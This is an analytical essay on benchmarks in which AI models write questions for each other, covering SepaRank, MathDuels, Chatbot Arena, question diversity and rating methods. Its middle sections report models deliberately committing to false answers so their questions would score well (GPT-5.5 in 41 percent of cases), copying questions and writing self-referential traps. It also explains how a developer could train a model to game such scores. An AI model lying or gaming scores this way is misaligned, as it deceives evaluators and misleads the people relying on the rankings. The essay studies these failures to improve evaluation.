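Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five companies in ten games of 20 rounds. Every model wrote one question per round, and five of the other ten answered it. Questions were short Python programs that return 1 or 0 in one version of the game, and plain language in the other. The researchers ran each program twice to confirm that it always gave the same result, but in both versions the answer the question writer had committed to counted as correct.

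Half of a model's score came from the variance its questions produced, and half from its accuracy as a solver. After each round, the researchers compared both parts with the other models' results, so a model gained points by doing better than average. *measuring intelligence beyond human*, an online summary of the paper, adds that solvers with better scores gradually appeared more often. This gave proposers more reason to write questions that separated the best models from each other.

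GPT-5.5 won the program version with 12.9 points, followed by GPT-5.4 with 9.7 and Qwen 3.7-Max with 3.3. GPT-4o mini came last with −6.9. The plain-language version produced nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93), but the gap between the top two was too small to distinguish from luck.

SepaRank scores also correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on established benchmarks. For single benchmarks, the correlation ranged from 0.95 on Winogrande, a test of common sense, to 0.61 on GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics. These figures are rough because they come from only 11 models, and agreement with older tests isn't enough to validate a new one.

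To save money, the models were run with little or no reasoning before they answered, which may have distorted the ranking. Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did badly, then improved in a later test that let them reason. Proposers could also write up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), about twelve times the solvers' limit of 8,192. Even without a secret, a proposer with that much more room can set a problem that a solver has no space to finish.

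In the program version, about 87 percent of commitments matched what the program returned. The false ones earned 2.4 times as much as the true ones. GPT-5.5, the winner, had the highest rate of false commitments of any proposer, at 41 percent. It sometimes used the same kind of program twice, with a true answer the first time and a false one the second.

One of these programs relied on a quirk of Python. A value called NaN ("not a number") isn't equal to itself, but a list containing it can be equal to itself, because Python compares lists by first checking whether their items are the same object. GPT-5.5 gave the true answer in one game and the false one in another. A solver needed to know the quirk and guess whether GPT-5.5 had given the true answer.

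The figure of 2.4 probably exaggerates how much lying helps. Some false commitments must have been honest mistakes, and a program that confuses its own author is likely to divide the solvers too. GPT-5.5 also made a large share of the false commitments, about 82 of 286 if every model submitted a program in every round (2,200 programs in total). Part of the difference may reflect a skilled proposer's questions rather than its lies. A fairer test would compare true and false commitments by the same model on programs of similar difficulty.

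Honest and helpful behaviour could lower a model's ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-lowest loss as a solver but finished fifth in the program version. Its commitments were true 97.5 percent of the time, 92 percent of its programs contained comments, and 70 percent explained the calculation as it went along. Solvers usually agreed on the answer, so the model earned little as a proposer.

### Questions about names, and questions in bundles

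Some proposers wrote questions about the players' pseudonyms. One question asked whether the reader's own name was among Carol, Mallory, Bob, Heidi and Judy. Answering it requires no ability beyond reading a name, but the correct answer differs from reader to reader. If two of the five solvers are on the list and everyone answers correctly about their own name, the reports are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the highest possible variance.

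A solver can do better by guessing which answer the proposer committed to. When solvers could see who had written each question, GPT-5.5 noticed that Judy seemed to answer such questions about herself. Judy's name wasn't on the latest list, so GPT-5.5 concluded that she had almost certainly committed to 0. If every solver reasoned like this, the variance would fall to 0 and the trick would stop working. Opus 4.8 sometimes failed to realize that the answer depended on its own pseudonym.

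Another proposer, Erin, asked whether exactly one of two statements was true, that 2 + 2 = 5 and that Erin had committed to 0 on this same question. The first is false, so the answer is yes if Erin committed to 0, which stands for no, and no otherwise. Whichever answer Erin commits to is therefore wrong. SepaRank allows this because its questions don't need a true answer, but knowledge and calculation don't help the solver.

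SepaRank's scoring formula doesn't protect against such questions as long as solvers respond to them differently, because it rewards disagreement whatever its cause. The AdvScore formula of Sung and colleagues, by contrast, penalizes disagreement among the most skilled people.

Proposers could also earn as much by copying another player's good question as by inventing one. All the players could see earlier questions, and a question that had divided one group of solvers would probably divide another. According to *measuring intelligence beyond human*, the share of repeated questions in the plain-language version rose from 3 percent in the first five rounds to 20 percent in the last five. SKATE's rule against repetition wouldn't stop models from copying each other, because it compares a new question only with the same model's earlier ones.

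A proposer can also combine many small questions into one. Suppose two solvers are 99 percent sure of each of 50 true statements, and two others are 95 percent sure. On a single statement, the variance of their reports is 0.0004. If the proposer asks whether all 50 are true, and the solvers treat the statements as independent, the first pair should report 0.99^50, or about 0.61, and the second pair 0.95^50, or about 0.08. The variance rises to 0.07, about 170 times as high.

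Han and colleagues point out that this may be a fair way to make a harder challenge, because getting every part right can require more knowledge and more careful work. *Good Benchmarks* distinguishes larger tasks that test something new, because the parts are hard to coordinate, from those that just give a model more chances to slip, although no single part is hard. The 50 statements are of the second kind. They reveal a real difference in knowledge between the two pairs but greatly exaggerate it. Han and colleagues didn't see any model use the tactic.

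### Is predicting a liar part of intelligence?

Han and colleagues defend the design by arguing that a proposer must understand other agents' abilities and intentions to write questions that separate them. Psychologists call this "theory of mind", and the researchers expect it to go along with general intelligence. Similarly, a teacher has to foresee which mistakes students will make to write a good exam. The strong correlation with other benchmarks fits this view.

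The models' written reasoning includes examples of the skill. After Erin committed to the false answer on whether 2 + 2 equals 4, Qwen 3.7-Max described her as unpredictable and reported 0.5, which guaranteed a loss of exactly 0.25. Kimi K2.7 noted that another player, Dave, kept asking whether the current year was 2025 and always committed to yes. Dave had also committed to yes for 2026, so Kimi reported 1 regardless of the actual year. Both moves were sensible in the game, but neither required solving the question.

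The scoring can even penalize a model for solving the problem. Suppose a proposer lies 41 percent of the time, as GPT-5.5 did, and asks about a program that returns 1. A solver that works through the program correctly and trusts the proposer reports 1, for an average loss of 0.41. A solver that doesn't read the program and reports 0.5 loses only 0.25. The best response is to solve the program and allow for lies by reporting 0.59, but this lowers the average loss only to 0.242, so nearly all the improvement comes from distrusting the proposer.

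If all the solvers adjusted in this way, lying would stop paying. Suppose a proposer lies at random with probability *r*, and a solver thinks the true answer is 1 with probability *q*. The solver should then report

*r* + *q*(1 − 2*r*).

When solvers doubt the proposer, all their reports move closer together, which multiplies the variance by (1 − 2*r*)². When *r* is 0.41, this factor is about 0.03, so even an excellent question would lose 97 percent of its reward. GPT-5.5's success suggests that many solvers weren't adjusting their reports this way, or disagreed about how much to adjust them.

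Lies can also hurt honest proposers. If solvers can't tell who wrote a question, they should allow for the average rate of false answers, which was 13 percent in the program version. By the same formula, every proposer's variance would then fall by about 45 percent, including an honest proposer's.

Whether this matters depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a model to negotiate or play poker may want to know how well it predicts and misleads other agents, but the score would mislead someone choosing a model to solve problems. If the test is supposed to measure problem-solving, a developer could game it by training its model to leave out helpful comments and sometimes give a false answer, which could raise the model's SepaRank score without making it any better at solving problems.

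In the program version, the organisers could prevent the lies by scoring solvers against what the program actually returns. Proposers could then earn the variance only by writing programs whose results solvers disagree about. Publishing the proposer and solver results separately would also help, since a strong solver like Opus 4.8 would no longer look weak for writing clear programs. Plain-language questions can't be checked this way, so honesty depends on solvers learning to distrust proposers who lie. Han and colleagues could measure honesty in the program version, and the share of true commitments did not change over 20 rounds.

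## Are participants' questions as unpredictable as they seem?

Even if every proposer plays fair, a developer can prepare for questions that nobody has written yet. It may know that counting problems come up often, even if it can't foresee that the next one will ask how many ways seven guests can sit at a round table. Training its model on thousands of such problems could raise the model's score without any leak.

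How much this helps depends on how evenly the questions are spread over types. Suppose a test has ten types of question, where one type makes up half the test and the other nine share the rest equally. A developer that raises its model's accuracy from 60 to 90 percent on the common type alone gains 15 points overall. If all ten types were equally common, the same training would gain only 3 points.

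A simple measure of this spread is the *effective number of types*,

1/Σp²,

where *p* is each type's share of the questions. The sum Σp² is the chance that two questions picked at random are of the same type. In the example, it is

0.5² + 9 × (0.5/9)² ≈ 0.278,

and 1/0.278 is 3.6. The test has ten types but is as concentrated as one with 3.6 equally common types. Another version of the measure, based on entropy, gives more weight to rare types and puts the same test at 6. The answer also depends on what counts as a type, since "mathematics" could be one type or fifty. Effective numbers are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula and similar categories.

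Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the score is for, as it does with practice on a benchmark's format. Readers who take the score as a measure of general ability are misled if the mix of questions mostly reflects the writers' habits.

### How often do people repeat themselves?

Chiang and colleagues used software to sort Chatbot Arena's prompts into 600 topics. The largest contained only 1 percent of the prompts, so the effective number of topics must be at least 100. Topics were far larger in *Search Arena* (2025), a study of a similar contest for models that search the web. Technology comparisons made up 22 percent of its prompts, market analysis 12.3 percent and entertainment characters 10.6 percent, which limits the effective number to about 13. Much of the difference may come from *Search Arena*'s broader categories rather than less varied questions.

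Questions can also cover many topics but involve only a few kinds of task. Requests for a poem about Paris and a poem about bees differ in topic but are much the same task. The topics have gaps too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer.

Some prompts repeat earlier ones. Arena's study *How Many User Prompts are New?* (2025) examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and classed roughly 75 percent of each day's prompts as fresh, meaning that they weren't too similar to any earlier prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found a similar share of repeats in 197,217 conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, where removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20 percent on average and by 26.5 percent in the worst month.

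These figures overstate how much a developer can prepare. Many repeats are greetings or come from one visitor sending the same prompt several times in a row. A better measure is the share of one month's prompts that recur the next month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 9 percent recurred in January in the same or nearly the same words.

The most useful repeats for a developer are favourite test questions, such as how many times the letter *r* appears in "strawberry". According to Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, users tend to repeat these when new models come out. Votes cast then decide a new model's first ranking, so its developer has a good reason to train it on these questions.

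### Do models have narrower habits?

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,477 problems from a school mathematics curriculum with problems that six language models wrote for the same units. It sorted the problems into nine types by what the student has to do, such as calculate a value, construct a graph or find the mistake in someone's reasoning.

Calculation made up 49 percent of the human-written problems and 81 percent of the models'. Calculation and construction together made up about 96 percent of the models' problems. These shares imply about 1.5 effective types for the models and between 2.1 and 3.7 for the people, depending on how the other 51 percent of the people's problems were divided among other types.

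The models in this study were writing ordinary practice problems and were not rewarded for originality. A duel rewards unexpected questions, but it also rewards repeating whatever worked before. In The Token Games, for example, the strongest proposers relied heavily on cryptography and hashing.

*Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (Chen, Zhang and Zhai, 2026) reports similar results from a tournament based on the television series *Squid Game*. The researchers entered 52 models in six elimination levels and repeated the tournament 20 times. In the level called Marbles, a model had to write questions that exploited its opponent's weaknesses, and it learned the result of each round before writing the next question. The models still asked mainly about factual knowledge. Almost all of them were better at answering questions than at stumping an opponent. On average, 9.7 models reached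 the level and fewer than one was eliminated there. The evidence about question types is rough, however, because the paper presents it as a word cloud rather than a count.

Adding participants may not make the questions much more varied, because different models can have similar habits. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) asked several models to write the questions that a specialised knowledge base should be able to answer. Given the same narrow task, the models wrote largely equivalent questions. The paper still recommends using more than one model, because a single one may miss some of what is needed.

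### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Models from different companies also seem to produce similar ideas in other kinds of open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 prompts with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 responses per prompt from each model. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. A score near 1 means that two texts say almost the same thing. The average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated prompts.

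Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison makes the models look more alike than they are. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles an advertisement. Using responses from many of the same models, they picked out pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lower end of the range between models.

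But the effect didn't disappear. In the original study, pairs of responses from the same model scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5 percent of them mentioned a river.

People have also long used rivers as a metaphor for time, so a fair test needs to compare models with human writers. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) does this for fiction. The researchers took prompts and stories from an online writing forum and gave the same prompts to ten models. The human stories were consistently less alike than stories by the same model. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that models' responses to open-ended prompts have become more alike since 2023. None of these studies measured questions written for a contest, but together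 they make it risky to assume that ten models will have ten different sets of habits.

### The strategic evaluation model

If the types of question are predictable, a developer can decide which ones are worth training for. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this decision as a game between a developer, who wants a high score, and an evaluator, who wants the model to do well at each task in proportion to how much it matters to society. A "task" here can be a whole type of question, such as translation or medical advice.

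Neither side knows every task. The developer may know about some that the evaluator has never thought of, and it doesn't know exactly which ones the evaluator can test. The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will score models and how it will choose the tasks.
2. The developer decides what to train its model for.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks, runs the test and publishes the score.

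Suppose three tasks matter equally and the evaluator can test only two. If it announces those two, the developer has no reason to work on the third. Suppose the evaluator instead keeps those two secret and picks one of them at random to test. If the developer thinks all three tasks are equally likely to come up, its best response is to train for all three, including the one the evaluator can't test.

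In equilibrium, then, the developer trains for the mix of tasks it expects. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4*B* × *d*,

where *B* is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task, and *d* is the distance between the mix the developer expects and the mix that matters. To find *d*, add up the differences between the two mixes and halve the total. If the developer expects three tasks in the proportions 50, 30 and 20 percent, and their real importance is 40, 30 and 30 percent, *d* is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4*B*. If the expected mix is exactly right, the loss is zero.

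This result depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator can test, and repeated tests gradually correct that mistake. If each round reveals *k* tasks, then after *t* rounds the developer has seen *kt* of them. For a developer that starts with the right mix in mind, the limit on the loss becomes

4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*),

where *N* is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks and 10 revealed per round, the loss after four rounds is at most 0.36*B*. By the fourteenth round the limit exceeds *B*. Since the loss can never be larger than *B* anyway, the formula no longer guarantees anything.

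The evaluator could reveal fewer tasks each time, but the scores would become noisier. Using 40 tasks instead of 10 roughly halves the noise but gives the developer four times as much information.

Truong and colleagues propose to keep correcting the mix of tasks. The evaluator looks for neglected tasks, for example through users' complaints or audits of which languages and skills the test covers, and adds them. A developer that studies the test then learns more and more about what matters. New questions drawn from the same mix don't have this effect, because the developer can keep specialising in that mix.

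The researchers tried this in a simulation with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator could initially test only four of them. Without corrections, the loss kept growing. When the evaluator replaced 10 or 20 percent of its mix each round with tasks closer to the gaps, the loss rose at first and then fell.

The simulated developer behaved as the theory assumes, so the experiment tests the mathematics rather than how real companies behave. Finding and adding neglected tasks is also slow in practice. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, although researchers published hundreds every year.

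When participants write a test's questions, their habits largely determine the mix of question types. That mix can stay the same even when every question is new, and a developer can learn it from a few published rounds.

### How a developer can learn the pattern

The most direct way to prepare for participants' questions is to study old ones. Arena has published a dataset of 140,000 recent conversations, which lets outsiders study the site but also gives developers practice material. Training on such data helped Cohere's small model answer similar questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that a developer can also use the questions without training on them, either to decide how much mathematics or poetry to include in its other training data or to have a model write many similar questions.

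A developer can also produce practice questions without a record of old ones through *self-play*, in which a model trains against a copy of itself. In R-Zero, one copy writes mathematics questions and the other answers each one several times. The question writer is rewarded most when half of the answers agree, which suggests that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. The answering copy then trains on the questions, treating its own most common answer to each as correct.

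Li, He and colleagues (*R-Diverse*, 2026) tested this method on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds but fell back to 42.9 by the fifth. An improved version reached 52.6 after five rounds. These gains carried over to questions that people had written, so by the definition used here they weren't merely gaming. But the researchers weren't trying to prepare a model for duels, and their results don't show how much such practice would raise a duel rating.

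Finally, a model can become familiar with the format of a test. Chen and colleagues suspect that this happened with older benchmarks and call it "evaluation paradigm contamination". In one level of the Squid Game tournament, a model works on a long task and must stop at random moments to produce a security code that follows a rule. Some weaker models passed by just changing the numbers in a given code until they added up to the required total. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that the models had learned methods for passing tests rather than particular answers.

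A model could also have found that shortcut on the spot, so the example is weak evidence of earlier practice. The multiple-choice experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues is more convincing, because newer models' lead over older ones depended on the format of otherwise identical questions. Duels also have formats, so a model that has practised writing Python puzzles with one hidden solution may beat an equally capable model that hasn't.

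### Can organisers make the questions less predictable?

The easiest remedy is to ask for more variety. When Tan and colleagues told models to write sets of varied problems, the share of calculation problems fell from 81 to 64 percent. The models used more varied words and numbers, but problems about analysing someone's reasoning or connecting two ideas remained nearly as rare as before. Schaeffer and colleagues also had mixed results with metaphors. Under their best instructions, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent among the responses they could classify. The effective number of ideas, by the entropy formula, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

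A stricter approach is to reject questions that resemble earlier ones, as SKATE does. How well this works depends on how the filter measures resemblance. R-Zero penalised questions with similar wording, but only within the current batch. As training continued, the penalties fell, while the share of questions that an AI judge considered equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71 to 84 percent. The question writer had learned to reuse the same problems with different stories. For instance, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits could return as one about cars and wheels.

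Li and colleagues made their system remember questions from earlier rounds and compare questions by what the solver has to do instead of by their wording. A model translates each question into a short program with neutral names such as *x* and *y*, so that the chickens and the cars produce nearly the same code. The share of repeats fell to 53 percent by the last round, which is a clear improvement but still more than half. The method works only for questions that can be turned into programs.

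Self-play doesn't always lead to repetition. In *Search Self-play* (2025), where a model wrote questions for a search agent, the topics stayed well balanced throughout training, but as on Chatbot Arena, balanced topics don't guarantee different tasks. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), arithmetic questions that a model wrote one at a time, while adapting to the solver, were much more varied than 6,400 it had written in advance in batches of 16. This suggests that live contests have a small advantage over question banks.

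Filters can also limit the most frequent repeats on a public site. In 2024 the group behind Chatbot Arena noticed that many new visitors began with a greeting, so it started counting the most common 0.1 percent of prompts less often (LMSYS, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*). This reduces the influence of prompts like "hello", but it doesn't catch requests for the same kind of poem that are worded differently.

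Organisers could instead change who writes the questions, since different people ask different things. On Arena, for example, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025, so a developer that had prepared only for English would have lost part of its advantage. Adding another language model as a question writer may achieve less if its questions resemble those of the other models. The study by Tan and colleagues suggests that people with relevant expertise would add more, though they would cost more.

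If the writers can't be changed, their questions can still be weighted differently. In the ten-type example, giving each type equal weight in the final score would reduce the gain from training on the common type from 15 points to 3. The score would be less precise, because nine-tenths of it would depend on half of the questions. With 100 questions, the margin of error would grow by about 28 percent. Someone would also have to sort the questions into types first, and equal weights are right only if all ten types matter equally.

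Delaying publication is the hardest remedy to assess, because there is little direct evidence on how well it works. In the strategic evaluation model, delay helps mainly when the mix of questions is changing. If organisers replace 10 percent of the mix each round, only about 35 percent of the original remains after ten rounds, so a log held back that long is a poor guide to the next test. If the mix never changes, developers get the same information ten rounds later.

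A delay also doesn't hide the questions that participants receive during the test. On Chatbot Arena, a developer that runs its own model sees every prompt sent to that model, so withholding the public dataset would mainly hurt smaller rivals. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) therefore argues in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* for releasing all the data, which would give every developer the same chance to practise. That would make the ranking fairer, but it would also help all developers specialise their models in what Arena's visitors like to ask.

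## Can scores be compared when participants face different questions?

New questions are harder to prepare for, but they also make scores harder to compare. If one model answers 80 of its 100 questions correctly and another answers 60 of a different 100, the first may be better or may just have had easier questions. In The Token Games, some proposers wrote far harder puzzles than others, so a solver's success rate depended heavily on which proposers it faced.

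Scores aren't perfectly comparable even when every participant faces all the others. In MathDuels, each model attempts all the problems except its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems, which the other models solved only 62.9 percent of the time, and it was the only model that didn't have to attempt them.

### The Rasch model

The usual remedy is to estimate how hard the items are at the same time as how good the solvers are. Xu and colleagues do this for MathDuels with the Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct answer is

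P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(*s* − *d*)),

where *s* is the solver's ability and *d* the item's difficulty. This is the formula behind AdvScore with γ fixed at 1, so it assumes that every item separates strong solvers from weak ones equally sharply.

A solver whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time. If ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73 percent, and if it exceeds difficulty by two units, the chance is 88 percent. The curve has the same shape as Elo's, and one unit corresponds to 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

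When all solvers face the same questions, the Rasch model ranks them the same way as a count of correct answers. When they face different questions, the rankings can differ because the model gives solvers credit for having been given harder ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends such methods for AI benchmarks because they can make scores less dependent on the mix of questions. It also warns that these methods treat questions as independent, which is doubtful for some benchmarks.

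### Linking separate groups

No formula can compare the scores of two groups of models that share no questions and no members. Suppose model A scores 73 percent on test X, model C scores 73 percent on test Y, and no model has taken both. If all the questions within a test are equally hard, each model's ability is one unit above the difficulty of its own test. But Y could be much harder than X, or much easier. Adding five units to the difficulty of Y and to the ability of every model that took it would not change any predicted score.

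Suppose another model, L, takes both tests and scores 50 percent on X and 27 percent on Y. L's ability equals the difficulty of X and is one unit below the difficulty of Y, so Y is one unit harder than X. C is therefore one unit better than A and should score about 88 percent on X. Exam designers call this step *linking*, and they call whatever the tests share an *anchor*. According to *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), anchors are typically items that appear in both tests or people who take both. Language models are convenient anchors because they can take every test, which few people can do.

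A link is only as precise as the anchor's scores. If each test has 100 items, the gap between X and Y estimated from L's results has a standard error of about 0.3 units, or 52 Elo points. More shared models or items would reduce the error. MathDuels has almost complete overlap, with 18 models attempting each of its 559 valid problems. On Chatbot Arena, most questions reach only two models, so the links have to rely on shared opponents.

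In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used linking to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, with scores for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks to keep the links reasonably strong. The method works least well at the limit of what models can do. Few models had done well on the newest benchmarks, so the researchers think they probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks are.

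### Does ability lie on one line?

The Rasch model gives each solver a single number, which implies that all solvers find the same items hard. This is a fair approximation for today's models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one underlying dimension accounts for about half the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. A second, much weaker dimension mainly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were better at working as agents than their general level suggested and worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

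One dimension may explain so much because models have a general ability that improves everything at once, or because developers are working separately on every skill that customers want. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look about the same either way. The difference matters for a contest because a proposer wins by finding a question that a strong opponent unexpectedly can't answer. If developers improve skills separately, there should be many such questions in areas they have neglected, and a single rating would predict the results poorly.

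### Cycles

The clearest failure of a single number is a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose three models differ in their best subjects:

| Subject | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | A | B | C |
| Geometry | B | C | A |
| Probability | C | A | B |

If the questions are spread evenly over the subjects and the better model in each subject always wins, A beats B in algebra and probability, B beats C in algebra and geometry, and C beats A in geometry and probability. Each model wins two-thirds of its contests against one rival and a third against the other. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same rating and so predicts that each model has an even chance of winning any contest.

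Researchers have found such cycles among language models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) identified one among three early chatbots on Chatbot Arena. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports another in more recent votes on tasks with images, where Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

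A single cycle is weak evidence, though. If three equally good models play each other once, there are eight possible sets of winners and two are cycles, so luck alone produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Player*, entered 20 models in board-game tournaments and counted an average of 93 cycles in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, but only 8 in chess. Each pair played once per tournament, so many of the cycles could be due to chance. Draws don't count towards a cycle, which may have kept the number in chess low.

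A better test is whether there is more cycling than chance would produce. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applied this test to 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. About 4.2 percent of the variation in the head-to-head results was cyclic, meaning that no set of ratings could reproduce it. In simulated votes where the Bradley–Terry model was exactly right, the cyclic share averaged 2.5 percent, and fewer than 1 in 100 simulations reached 4.2 percent. The cycles therefore seem to be real but small. They were strongest for programming questions. Their cause is unclear, because combining votes from different people on different subjects can create a cycle even if every voter is consistent, as in the example above.

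Cycles also don't have to affect first place. In all the data that Gharat and colleagues examined, one model beat each of the others in a majority of their contests. But the data came from public votes on questions that nobody had designed to exploit a particular model, and contests in which the participants write the questions may produce more cycles.

### Who else is in the pool?

When one number per participant can't account for the results, a participant's rating also depends on who else takes part. Suppose a near-copy of C joins the three models in the table and all the pairs play equally often. B usually beats both C and the copy, while A usually loses to both. B therefore moves to the top, about 58 Elo points ahead of A, although no model has become better or worse and A still wins two-thirds of its contests against B.

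Removing one model can change which of the others ranks first, even without a cycle. In an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, A beats both B and C about 60 percent of the time, and B beats C about 88 percent of the time. Only A beats every other model, but a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because it wins so often against C. If C leaves, A moves into first place. A developer who understood this could gain by entering an extra model that loses badly to their main one but does reasonably well against rivals.

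Near-copies of a question have a similar effect. In a simulation from *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest Elo rating. The models came to specialise in the skill that the starting questions happened to test most. The specialisation became stronger when the researchers also added questions chosen for how well they separated the models.

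Liu and colleagues propose replacing the average with a game between three players, one choosing questions and two choosing models. The ratings come from an equilibrium of the game, a set of choices where no player could do better by changing only their own. Extra copies of a model or question don't change the equilibrium. *Deviation Ratings*, by Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), develops another method with the same property. But ignoring copies can discard useful information about how often users ask each kind of question. If most users ask for help with programming, a buyer may want those questions to count for more.

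### How the weights decide the winner

A contest that scores both asking and answering has to combine the two, and there is no neutral way to do it. Xu and colleagues give each role half the weight in MathDuels because they consider writing problems as important as solving them. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a solver rating of 2,214 and an author rating of 1,624. GPT-5.4 has 2,268 and 1,473. Their overall ratings depend on the weight as follows:

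| Weight on solving | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the published rule) | 1,919 | 1,870 |
| 60% | 1,978 | 1,950 |
| 90% | 2,155 | 2,188 |
| 100% | 2,214 | 2,268 |

If *w* is the weight on solving, Gemini's lead is 151(1 − *w*) − 54*w*. The lead reaches zero when *w* is 151/205, or about 74 percent, and GPT-5.4 comes first at any greater weight. Someone who needs a model to solve problems but never to write them should put all the weight on solving.

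Solver and author ratings have equal weight, but differences in solving tend to affect the final order more. The 19 models' solver ratings range over about 1,000 points, and their author ratings over about 600.

The author ratings also depend partly on a less visible choice, the strength of a penalty for extreme difficulties. The Rasch model can't assign a finite difficulty to a problem that every solver answered correctly, because calling it even easier always improves the fit. Xu and colleagues add a mild penalty to prevent this. An author's rating is the average difficulty of its problems, including any that everyone solved, so the penalty affects the rating. MathDuels publishes the two ratings separately, which lets readers choose their own weights, but the author rating still depends on the penalty.

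### What does agreement with older tests prove?

Designers of new contests usually defend them by showing that they rank models in much the same order as established benchmarks. But Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few if any benchmarks have been properly validated, so a new one can only be compared with others that may be invalid themselves. The argument is close to circular for participant-written tests, because their designers treat agreement with the benchmarks they hope to replace as a sign of success.

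The samples of models are also small. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, and it used 15. If the true rank correlation is near zero, the standard error is about 0.27 with 15 models, 0.33 with ten, and 0.45 with six, the number in the main game that Gould and colleagues ran for SKATE. An early version of The Token Games compared ten models and found a correlation of 0.58 with Humanity's Last Exam, which is compatible with a true value from slightly below zero to nearly 0.9.

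Even a precise correlation can hide the errors that matter most. If a new test reverses the order of the three best of ten models and ranks the other seven correctly, the rank correlation is still 0.95. Most people read a leaderboard to find out which of the leading models is best, and this test would rank the third-best model first.

High correlations between benchmarks are common. Epoch AI's page on benchmark correlations gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and programming. One would therefore expect a test of almost anything to have a correlation of roughly 0.7 with a reasoning benchmark. Including old models raises the correlation further because, as Epoch AI explains in its newsletter, models released years apart differ on nearly every task.

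Desai and colleagues found the same pattern across 53 models and dozens of benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. In a comparison covering reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing an answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. This may partly explain why SKATE, which uses multiple choice, agreed better with two multiple-choice tests than with Humanity's Last Exam.

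Agreement with other tests rules out some failures. A strong correlation makes it unlikely that a contest's results are mostly noise, and a ranking that had nothing in common with other tests would need a good explanation. The evidence that a test measures a particular ability is more convincing if it agrees with other tests of that ability and disagrees with tests of different ones. Desai and colleagues found that OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, passes this check. But SepaRank agreed more closely with a test of common sense than with one of school mathematics, which leaves open what its score measures.

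None of this shows that a contest resists gaming. To test that, researchers could train one copy of a model on the items of an old benchmark, leave another copy unchanged and enter both in the contest. If the first copy's benchmark score rose but its contest rating did not, the contest would have resisted at least that kind of gaming.

### Ranks and thresholds

A rating describes how a participant compares with others. Safety rules often depend on something else, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network without help. A lead of 400 points over another model doesn't show this, because both models might be able to do it, or neither.

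The zero point is also arbitrary. MathDuels sets Grok 4.1 Fast at 1,500 points, and Henniger and Poesia gave 1,000 to whichever model came first in alphabetical order. If a contest instead kept the average of all participants at 1,500, a model whose ability never changed would lose points whenever a stronger one joined. The ability needed to reach a threshold such as 1,800 points would therefore change as new models joined.

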